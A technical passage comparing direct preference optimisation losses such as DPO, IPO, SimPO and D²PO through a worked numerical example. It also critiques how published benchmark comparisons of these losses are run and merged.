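| Rejected, 8 tokens | −0.8, 0, then six of 0.2 | −1.2, −0.4, then six of −0.2 |

The next table applies six losses to the pair. The "push" on a token is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the token's log-probability, so a positive push makes the token more likely. Where the push varies along the response, the table gives its value at the first and last tokens. D²PO and DMPO use $\gamma = 0.9$, and each token counts as a turn in DMPO. SimPO uses $\beta = 2.5$ and $\kappa = 1.4$, the values that Meng and colleagues chose for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the other losses use $\beta = 1$.

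| Loss | Gap before β | Loss | Push on chosen tokens | Push on rejected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.513 | 0.401 | −0.401 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 0.15 | 0.621 | 0.116 | −0.058 |
| D²PO | 0.93 | 0.333 | 0.283 to 0.206 | −0.283 to −0.135 |
| DMPO | 1.43 | 0.214 | 0.193 to 0.041 | −0.193 to −0.016 |
| IPO | 0.40 | 0.360 | 1.200 | −1.200 |
| SimPO | −0.20 | 2.039 | 0.544 | −0.272 |

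D²PO and DMPO have larger gaps than DPO because the log-ratios that favour the chosen response come early. Its first token has become more likely, and the rejected response's first token less likely. If each response had the same log-ratios in reverse order, DPO's gap would still be 0.40, but D²PO's would fall to −0.06 and DMPO's to −0.77, so these two losses would treat the pair as wrongly ranked.

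Under SimPO, the pair is already wrongly ranked, because the policy's average log-probability per token is −0.55 for the chosen response and −0.35 for the rejected one. CPO also has no reference model, but it uses summed log-probabilities. The rejected response has more tokens and therefore a lower total, so the gap is +0.6 in favour of the chosen response and the pair is correctly ranked.

At $\beta = 1$, IPO pushes three times as hard as DPO on this pair, but it aims for a gap of 1. If the gap reached 1.5, IPO would narrow it with a push of −1.0 on each chosen token, while DPO would still widen it with a push of 0.18. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target gap is 10, and the pair's current gap is only 4% of that.

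TDPO also needs the full next-token distributions, which the log-probabilities above determine if we assume a vocabulary of only two tokens. The sequential KLs are then 0.39 for the chosen response and 0.67 for the rejected one, giving a margin of 0.13 for TDPO₁ and 0.26 for TDPO₂ with $\alpha = 0.5$. Both margins are below DPO's 0.40 because the policy has moved further from the reference on the rejected response.

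At the more usual $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which scales the update, lies between 0.46 and 0.50 for the first four rows of the table. Nearly all the difference between their updates therefore comes from the token weights.

### Losses that score each response separately

Some losses act on the chosen and rejected responses separately, while others, such as DPO, act on the gap between them. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, call the first kind pointwise and the second pairwise. A pointwise loss generally has a gradient towards raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together, but they prove that a pairwise loss has none.

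In the worked pair, the implicit rewards at $\beta = 1$ are 0.8 and 0.4. DPO's pushes on the two rewards are 0.401 and −0.401, which add up to zero. One pointwise loss, noise contrastive alignment (NCA), is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta(y_w)) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta h_\theta(y_w)) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta h_\theta(y_l)).$$

NCA pushes the chosen reward by −0.035 and the rejected one by −0.299. It lowers the chosen reward because its terms balance at a reward of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and this response's reward is already above that.

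NCA's sensitivity to the level of the scores can help, because NCA reacts when both responses become less likely by the same factor and DPO does not. But Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that a pointwise loss uses some of the model's capacity to adjust the general level for each prompt, which doesn't help rank the responses.

### What β and the learning rate can absorb

Multiplying every token weight by the same constant is the same as multiplying $\beta$ by that constant. If every response in a dataset had 200 tokens, length-normalised DPO at $\beta = 20$ would be DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant is equivalent to changing the learning rate under plain gradient descent, and adaptive optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel the factor.

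Changing $\beta$ and the learning rate cannot remove differences in how the losses weight tokens relative to one another. On the worked pair, DPO at $\beta = 2.32$ has the same margin as D²PO at $\beta = 1$, and so the same loss of 0.333. Its push on every token has magnitude 0.658. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 2.32 reduces the effective push to 0.283, which matches D²PO at the first token of each response. At the last rejected token, however, D²PO's push is less than half that size.

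For the same reason, length normalisation changes the relative push on chosen and rejected tokens when the responses differ in length. In the worked pair, the chosen response is half as long as the rejected one, so each of its tokens gets twice the push. DPO gives chosen and rejected tokens equal pushes at every $\beta$, so changing $\beta$ can't reproduce this effect.

Adjusting the learning rate can partly compensate for the choice of loss curve. On this pair, IPO with a third of DPO's learning rate would take the same step as DPO. But on a pair with a gap of 1.5, the two losses push in opposite directions, so no learning rate makes them match on data that contains both pairs.

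Gorbatovski and colleagues prove more generally that, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the gradients of IPO, SimPO, NCA and two other losses point in the same direction as DPO's. This happens because a small $\beta$ gives every pair nearly the same weight, whatever the curve. However, the proof for SimPO assumes that DPO also averages over tokens, which the original DPO does not. When the two responses differ in length, the gradients of the original SimPO and DPO losses do not align at any $\beta$. The theorem also compares gradients at a fixed policy. The gaps grow during a long training run, so $\beta\Delta$ may become large enough for the curve to matter again.

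Changing the divergence has the same effect as changing $\beta$ only while the policy is close to the reference model. Early in training, the Jensen-Shannon link acts like DPO at half the $\beta$, and χPO acts like DPO at twice the $\beta$. In the worked pair, the chosen response is already 2.2 times as likely as under the reference, and the rejected one 1.5 times. At $\beta = 1$, forward KL gives pushes of 0.200 on each chosen token and −0.298 on each rejected one, whereas χPO gives 0.785 and −0.607. No $\beta$ lets DPO reproduce either pattern, because its pushes on chosen and rejected tokens are always equal in size.

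Offsets that vary between pairs also remain. The main one comes from the reference model, and its importance depends on the data. Shao and colleagues found that reference gaps on UltraFeedback were closer to zero on average, and varied less, when the model had generated the responses itself. They used this to justify a reference-free version of D²PO, which replaces each log-ratio with the policy's log-probability. Dropping the reference model changes the gap on the worked pair from 0.93 to 0.50, so the offset matters a good deal here. Their best reference-free model nonetheless scored 62.4% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

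SimPO's fixed target, $\kappa$, is closer to a matter of scale, but it needs its own tuning. The ratio $\kappa/\beta$ is the gap in average log-probability at which a pair's weight falls to one half. Copying $\kappa$ while changing $\beta$ therefore changes this gap, which ranges from 0.12 to 0.80 in Meng and colleagues' four main settings.

### Four properties that no loss combines

Four properties seem desirable in a loss:

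- **An exact KL reading:** its optimum is also the optimum of a reward objective with a KL penalty.
- **Indifference to length:** the margin stays the same if every token in both responses gains the same log-ratio.
- **A bounded target:** the best gap is finite even when all labels agree.
- **A signal on every token:** no token has a weight of zero.

We can test whether each loss depends on response length by adding 0.1 to every log-ratio in the worked pair, which makes every token about 10% more likely. The rejected response has four more tokens, so DPO's gap falls by 0.4, from 0.40 to zero. D²PO's gap falls from 0.93 to 0.70 and DMPO's from 1.43 to 1.27, while the gaps for length-normalised DPO and SimPO do not change.

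| Loss | Exact KL reading | Indifferent to length | Bounded target | Signal on every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| IPO | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| R-DPO | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Length-normalised DPO | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| SimPO | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| TDPO₁ | For the one-step objective | No | No | Yes |
| TDPO₂ | No | No | No | Yes |
| D²PO | Yes | No | No | Yes, but it fades |
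| DMPO | No | No | No | Yes, but it fades |
| Frequent-token mask | No | No | No | No |

R-DPO can shorten responses, but it fails the length test because its penalty is fixed for each pair and does not depend on the policy. SimPO's loss keeps increasing the margin after the policy reaches its target, $\kappa$. At that point, the pair still has a weight of one half, the same as an untrained pair in DPO.

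No loss in the table has all four properties, and there is a simple reason. For an exact KL reading, a token's weight can depend only on the prefix. For indifference to length, the weights have to add up to the same total in both responses. Now take a response that ends after ten tokens and another that shares its first nine tokens and then continues to twenty. Both have the same prefix at each of the first ten positions, so those weights are equal. The totals can match only if the other ten weights are zero, which would leave half of the longer response without a signal. (The argument applies to any weighted sum of log-ratios with non-negative weights and an offset that does not depend on the policy.)

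A designer can therefore have at most three of the four. IPO is sensitive to length, while a squared loss on averaged log-ratios would lose the exact KL interpretation. The curve and the token weights are separate choices, so a squared curve can be combined with the weights of D²PO or Se-DPO, but a bounded target would then apply to the weighted gap and not to $\Delta$.

### The 2026 unification

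Raheja and Pochhi classify preference-learning methods along three axes: the model of preference, the form of regularisation and the source of the data. The data axis adds the most to the formula above, which doesn't specify where the pairs come from. The same loss can have a different optimum when the policy generates its own comparisons. For example, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, the online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD. Nash-MD searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, a goal that still makes sense when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

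The classification also covers reinforcement learning methods such as PPO, so readers can use it to compare a change of loss with a change of training method. But it is too coarse for choosing among the losses here, because it doesn't account for token weights or discounting. DPO, D²PO and TGDPO would all fall in the same cell, with a Bradley-Terry model, an implicit KL penalty and offline data, even though DPO and D²PO have gaps of 0.40 and 0.93 on the worked pair. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) organises the field by research question instead, and treats feedback on steps and tokens as a separate topic.

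The unifying formula is also narrower than Raheja and Pochhi suggest. They apply a convex function $\Psi$ to the DPO margin and call the result ΨPO, but the original ΨPO objective, from Azar and colleagues, applies $\Psi$ to the preference probability. Raheja and Pochhi's version is the family of curves that Tang and colleagues studied. Raheja and Pochhi also list KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO (an online reinforcement learning method) as special cases. However, their formula requires both a preference pair and a reference model, and each of these methods lacks one of these.

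In explaining why both responses can become less likely, they wrongly say that DPO's gradient is larger for the rejected response's log-probability than for the chosen one's whenever the chosen response is more likely. The two are always equal in size, as the pushes of 0.401 and −0.401 show and the gradient in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) confirms. The claim would be correct for probabilities instead of log-probabilities. In the worked pair, the chosen response has a probability of 0.111 and the rejected one 0.061, and the derivatives with respect to these probabilities are 3.6 and 6.6 in size.

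Raheja and Pochhi also contradict themselves on mode collapse, where a policy's output loses its variety. In their introduction they attribute it to overly strong KL penalties, but in their table of failure modes they attribute it to weak regularisation and recommend a stronger penalty. On this point, the table is the better guide for anyone using the classification to diagnose a failed run, because it agrees with the formula for the optimal policy.

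## Running and reading an experimental comparison

The worked pair shows how the losses differ, but only experiments can show whether those differences produce better models. Most published experiments follow the same procedure, and this section explains how it works and where its results are misleading.

### The usual test

The roughly 60,000 prompts come from UltraFeedback. As in the D²PO experiments, the starting model usually generates five responses to each prompt at a sampling temperature of 0.8, and a reward model, often ArmoRM, selects the best and worst as a preference pair. Training then makes one pass over the pairs.

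Researchers then test the trained model on up to three benchmarks, each with a strong language model as the judge:

| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 general instructions | Compares the response with one from GPT-4 Turbo | Raw and length-controlled win rates |
| Arena-Hard | 500 harder, mostly technical prompts | Compares the response with one from an early GPT-4 | Win rate |
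| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | Marks each answer out of 10 | Average score |

AlpacaEval computes its length-controlled win rate by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the responses. It then reports the predicted win rate for responses of equal length. This removes the average effect of length, but not of other features that judges favour, such as headings and lists.

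Judges may also be biased towards whichever response comes first, or towards responses that resemble their own. Shao and colleagues note that the reward model used to label their training pairs tends to prefer longer responses, so training on those pairs encourages length as well as quality. If the judge shares a preference with the reward model, a loss that follows the labels more closely will score higher, even where that preference is a bad one.

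In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested how much the ranking of hyperparameter settings depends on the judge. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with DPO at nine shared combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, and had two different models judge the same responses. The two judges' rankings of the nine combinations correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 for models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. At 0.6 billion the correlation was −0.27, so comparing settings on very small models is a poor way to save compute. Agreement between the judges also doesn't rule out a bias they share.

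### Why tables from different papers cannot be merged

Two papers already familiar from the discussion of token weights trained the same public model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on UltraFeedback prompts with ArmoRM as the labeller. One is the D²PO paper by Shao and colleagues, and the other is the TGDPO paper by Zhu and colleagues. The win rates below are not length-controlled:

| | D²PO paper | TGDPO paper |
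|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, before preference training | 39.1% | 30.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, DPO | 46.2% | 40.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| Arena-Hard, before preference training | 27.6% | 21.4% |
| Arena-Hard, DPO | 42.4% | 36.2% |
| Arena-Hard, SimPO | 41.9% | 28.1% |

Neither team trained the model in the first row, yet its scores differ by 8.5 points. The sampling settings, the prompt template or the version of the judge could each cause such a gap. The model's length-controlled win rates also differ, at 40.1% in the D²PO paper and 26.0% in the SimPO paper.

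Merging the results tables from the TGDPO and D²PO papers would place TGDPO, at 42.5% on AlpacaEval 2, below DPO, at 46.2%, although TGDPO beats DPO by 1.7 points in its own paper. D²PO beats DPO by 1.2 points on the same measure. Both leads are far smaller than the gap between the two papers' untrained baselines.

Subtracting the baseline does not reliably reconcile the two papers' results. DPO gains 14.8 points on Arena-Hard in both, but SimPO gains 14.3 points in one paper and 6.7 in the other, and DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 is 7.1 points in one and 10.2 in the other.

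Copied baselines cause the same difficulty inside a single table. *Se-DPO* probably took its baselines from the TGDPO paper. If so, its 9.8-point lead over DPO compares a new run with old ones. The version with frozen credits offers some reassurance, because it stays close to ordinary DPO and scored 41.2% against DPO's 40.8%. Such close scores would be unlikely if the two evaluations differed as much as those in the table above.

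A baseline can be weak even when the same team trains both it and the new method. With the PairRM labels in the TGDPO paper, DPO's win rates at its two values of $\beta$ differed by about three times TGDPO's lead over the better one. The stopping point mattered even more. When Zhu and colleagues kept training until the loss converged, DPO's win rate fell from 41.7% to 30.7%, and SimPO's fell from 39.8% to 4.6%.

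### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues try to remove these differences in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They classify eight losses by how they score a response and by whether they are pairwise or pointwise. Most score a response by its log-ratio to the reference model. ORPO and the related loss ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) use the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the response's typical token probability.

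ORPO and ASFT were the awkward cases, because their designers meant them to replace supervised fine-tuning and gave them no $\beta$. ASFT's preference term simplifies to

$$-\log p_w - \log(1-p_l),$$

which is two separate yes-or-no classification losses. The expression already contains a supervised term on the chosen response, $-\log p_w$, and ORPO's preference term contains it too. The researchers therefore suspected that the extra supervised term in both losses was redundant. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback:

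| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ORPO with supervised term | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| Fine-tuned | ORPO with supervised term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuned | ORPO without it | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| Base | ASFT with supervised term | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuned | ASFT with supervised term | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuned | ASFT without it | 16.4% | 10.6% |
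| Fine-tuned | DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

The table suggests that the improvement came from removing the supervised term from the loss, since starting from a fine-tuned model did not help while that term remained. This is a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that a separate supervised stage helps. It agrees with earlier results in which a supervised term protected other abilities but lowered chat scores.

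Multiplying the log-odds by a tuned $\beta$, instead of leaving $\beta = 1$, raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. Much of ASFT's apparent weakness therefore came from a badly chosen $\beta$.

### What remained after tuning

With every loss in the same two-stage form, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each, usually with several learning rates. The mathematics column is the average accuracy of Qwen 2.5 14B over six benchmarks, after separate training on mathematics pairs:

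| Loss | Type | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 2.6% | 24.0% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% | 31.0% |
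| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% | 30.8% |

APO-Zero is a form of anchored preference optimisation, and Cal-DPO (calibrated DPO) adds to DPO a fixed target for each response's log-ratio.

Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one in both columns. If the grouping has no effect, the probability of such a complete separation is 1 in 70, or 0.014, because there are 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four. The same separation appeared on Mistral 7B. Among the pairwise losses, the Arena-Hard intervals overlap, at about two points either way, and no loss led everywhere. Using log-odds instead of a log-ratio as the score made no consistent difference.

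The separation disappeared on other tasks. On the Reddit summaries, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%. The two groups also overlapped on UltraFeedback with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and on mathematics with Qwen 2.5 7B. Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation is that pointwise losses waste capacity, which would matter only on moderately difficult tasks, where capacity is scarce but the model can still learn the task.

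The tuning grid could also explain part of the gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four pointwise losses did best at $3\times10^{-7}$, the lowest learning rate tried, and might have improved at a lower one. DPO and IPO did best at $10^{-6}$, the highest, so they may be undertuned as well. The search budgets were also unequal. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO was tried at only one learning rate and DPO at three. On Qwen, ORPO was tried with 13 values of $\beta$ and DPO with six.

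Still, the study is the best evidence that tuning accounts for many published differences. DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.005 on Mistral and 0.1 on mathematics with Qwen 2.5 7B. A chat comparison that fixes DPO's $\beta$ at the customary 0.1 therefore probably understates DPO's performance.

The study also tested the forward-KL version of f-DPO, which scored 28.4% on mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter model, 4.4 points below DPO. This supports the earlier finding that forward KL performs somewhat worse. Most losses reached at least 95% of their full-data chat score with only 5–10% of the supervised data, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 examples.

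### Independent tests of 2026

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared 20 losses in one codebase, including IPO, KTO, CPO, ORPO, SimPO, β-DPO and DPO-Positive. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B five times with each loss, on pairs the model had generated for GSM8K problems. DPO's average accuracy was 49.8%. No loss significantly beat it after correction for 19 comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

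DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so with five runs each, another loss had to lead by about six points to pass Li's significance threshold. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points therefore counted as "no significant difference". The test rules out large gains, but it doesn't support Li's summary that the choice of loss is worth only about one point.

Li also used the same settings for every loss. Li ran SimPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a target margin of 0.5, so a pair's weight would fall to one half only when the chosen response's typical token probability was about 150 times the rejected one's. With the SimPO paper's settings, the required ratio is 1.1 to 2.2. SimPO's poor result is therefore evidence against this configuration more than against SimPO itself.

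With the same settings on a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored 85.8%, DPO 83.9%, IPO 81.4% and KTO 80.2%. Li attributes this reversal in ranking to scale, but SimPO's two-point lead over DPO doesn't establish which is better, because the two scores effectively come from one run each. A bug had given runs with different seeds identical data, and the reported standard deviation of zero for DPO and SimPO at this size suggests that it affected those runs.

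A smaller test points the same way. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO at writing reviews in the style of particular Amazon users. (Its reference for CPO is to constrained policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement learning method, so the CPO result needs care.)

Neither Li nor Gorbatovski and colleagues tested a loss that discounts tokens or gives them individual weights. The limited outside evidence on those losses comes largely from papers that propose a competing method. In the re-runs described earlier, TDPO₂ and ConfPO did worse than DPO, and DMPO did no better than ETO. These results are useful, but a team has more reason to tune its own method than a rival's. D²PO and Se-DPO most need a neutral test, because their published gains are among the larger ones.

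### Setting up a fair comparison

The first step is to evaluate the untrained checkpoint with the exact code, prompt template, judge and sampling settings used for the trained models. If its score differs from the published score for that checkpoint, published scores for trained models can't serve as baselines, and a model has to be retrained with each loss in the comparison.

The next step is to give each loss the same number of tuning runs. Mahadik and colleagues found that, for a 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations of DPO's learning rate and $\beta$ differed by 295 Elo points, which means the best would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO's whole improvement over the fine-tuned model was 176 points, and the worst combinations ended below that model. Good settings did not reliably transfer to other model sizes or datasets, so borrowing DPO's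 settings from another paper is not a substitute for tuning it.

Equal budgets also matter because the best of many noisy scores is too high. Suppose all of a loss's settings are equally good and each benchmark score has an independent standard error of 1.3 points, roughly that of a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate. On average, the best of six settings will look about 1.6 points better than it is, and the best of 24 about 2.5 points. Choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another removes this bias. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* selects DPO checkpoints on held-out UltraFeedback prompts and keeps AlpacaEval for the final test.

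Validation loss is not a good way to select settings, even though it takes no extra compute. When Mahadik and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest loss, its chat score was on average slightly below the midpoint between the best and worst scores, and for the smallest model it was the worst setting. Short runs are a better way to save compute, since they found that the ranking of settings was already informative after 20–30% of training. Testing a grid of four learning rates and six values of $\beta$ this way takes about as much compute as six full runs. The settings that do best still need full runs, because with some losses performance improves quickly and then collapses.

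The selected setting for each loss then needs several training runs with different seeds. Confidence intervals in papers often leave out the variation between seeds. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) says that its intervals cover the choice of evaluation prompts but not the choice of training seed. The number of runs needed depends on how much results vary between seeds. To detect a two-point difference 80% of the time, a team needs about three runs per loss if the standard deviation is 0.6 points, but more than 20 if it is 2.3 points, as in Li's DPO runs.

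A report of the comparison should plot quality against the KL measured on fresh samples, using several checkpoints from each run. If only final checkpoints are compared, a loss can look better because its run stopped nearer the peak of its over-optimisation curve. The report should also give both raw and length-controlled win rates, with the average response length beside each.

A comparison should report on-policy and off-policy results separately, because the ranking of losses can differ between them. In the D²PO paper, on-policy training gave Llama 3 8B length-controlled win rates of 53.5% with D²PO, 50.3% with SimPO and 46.0% with IPO. With off-policy training on the original UltraFeedback responses, IPO came first at 45.7%, D²PO reached 43.0% and SimPO fell to 0.8%. DPO training on those responses gave a raw win rate of 37.4%, below the untrained model's 39.1%.

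Chat benchmarks also miss damage to other skills. In the D²PO experiments, DPO raised Gemma 2 9B's chat scores, but the model's score on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit formatting and content rules, fell from 71.9% to 60.1%. On Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 61.7% to 56.7%, while TruthfulQA rose from 51.6% to 56.4%. A fair comparison should report each of these tests separately, along with mathematics and code. In Mahadik and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter runs, the best learning rate for these fixed-answer tests was five times the best one for chat, so a team has to decide in advance which to tune for.

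For a discounted or token-weighted loss, two controls suggested earlier are also worth the extra compute: DPO with $\beta$ adjusted to match the new loss's typical total weight, and the new loss with its weights shuffled within each response.

### What even a fair test cannot settle

A team that did all this would know which loss worked best for its model, data and judges. To find out whether people prefer the winning model's answers, it would have to ask people. The ranking also might not hold for a model ten times larger, since settings can rank differently even between neighbouring sizes of Qwen3.

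A loss can win a comparison even if the theory behind it is wrong. If a token-weighted loss beats a version with its token scores shuffled, the scores contain useful information about tokens. That information might concern which tokens made the response better, or only which wording the reward model and the judge both rate highly. Telling these apart requires pairs in which the decisive token is known, such as solutions that differ in a single wrong step, and a test of whether the model then corrects that step in problems it has not seen.
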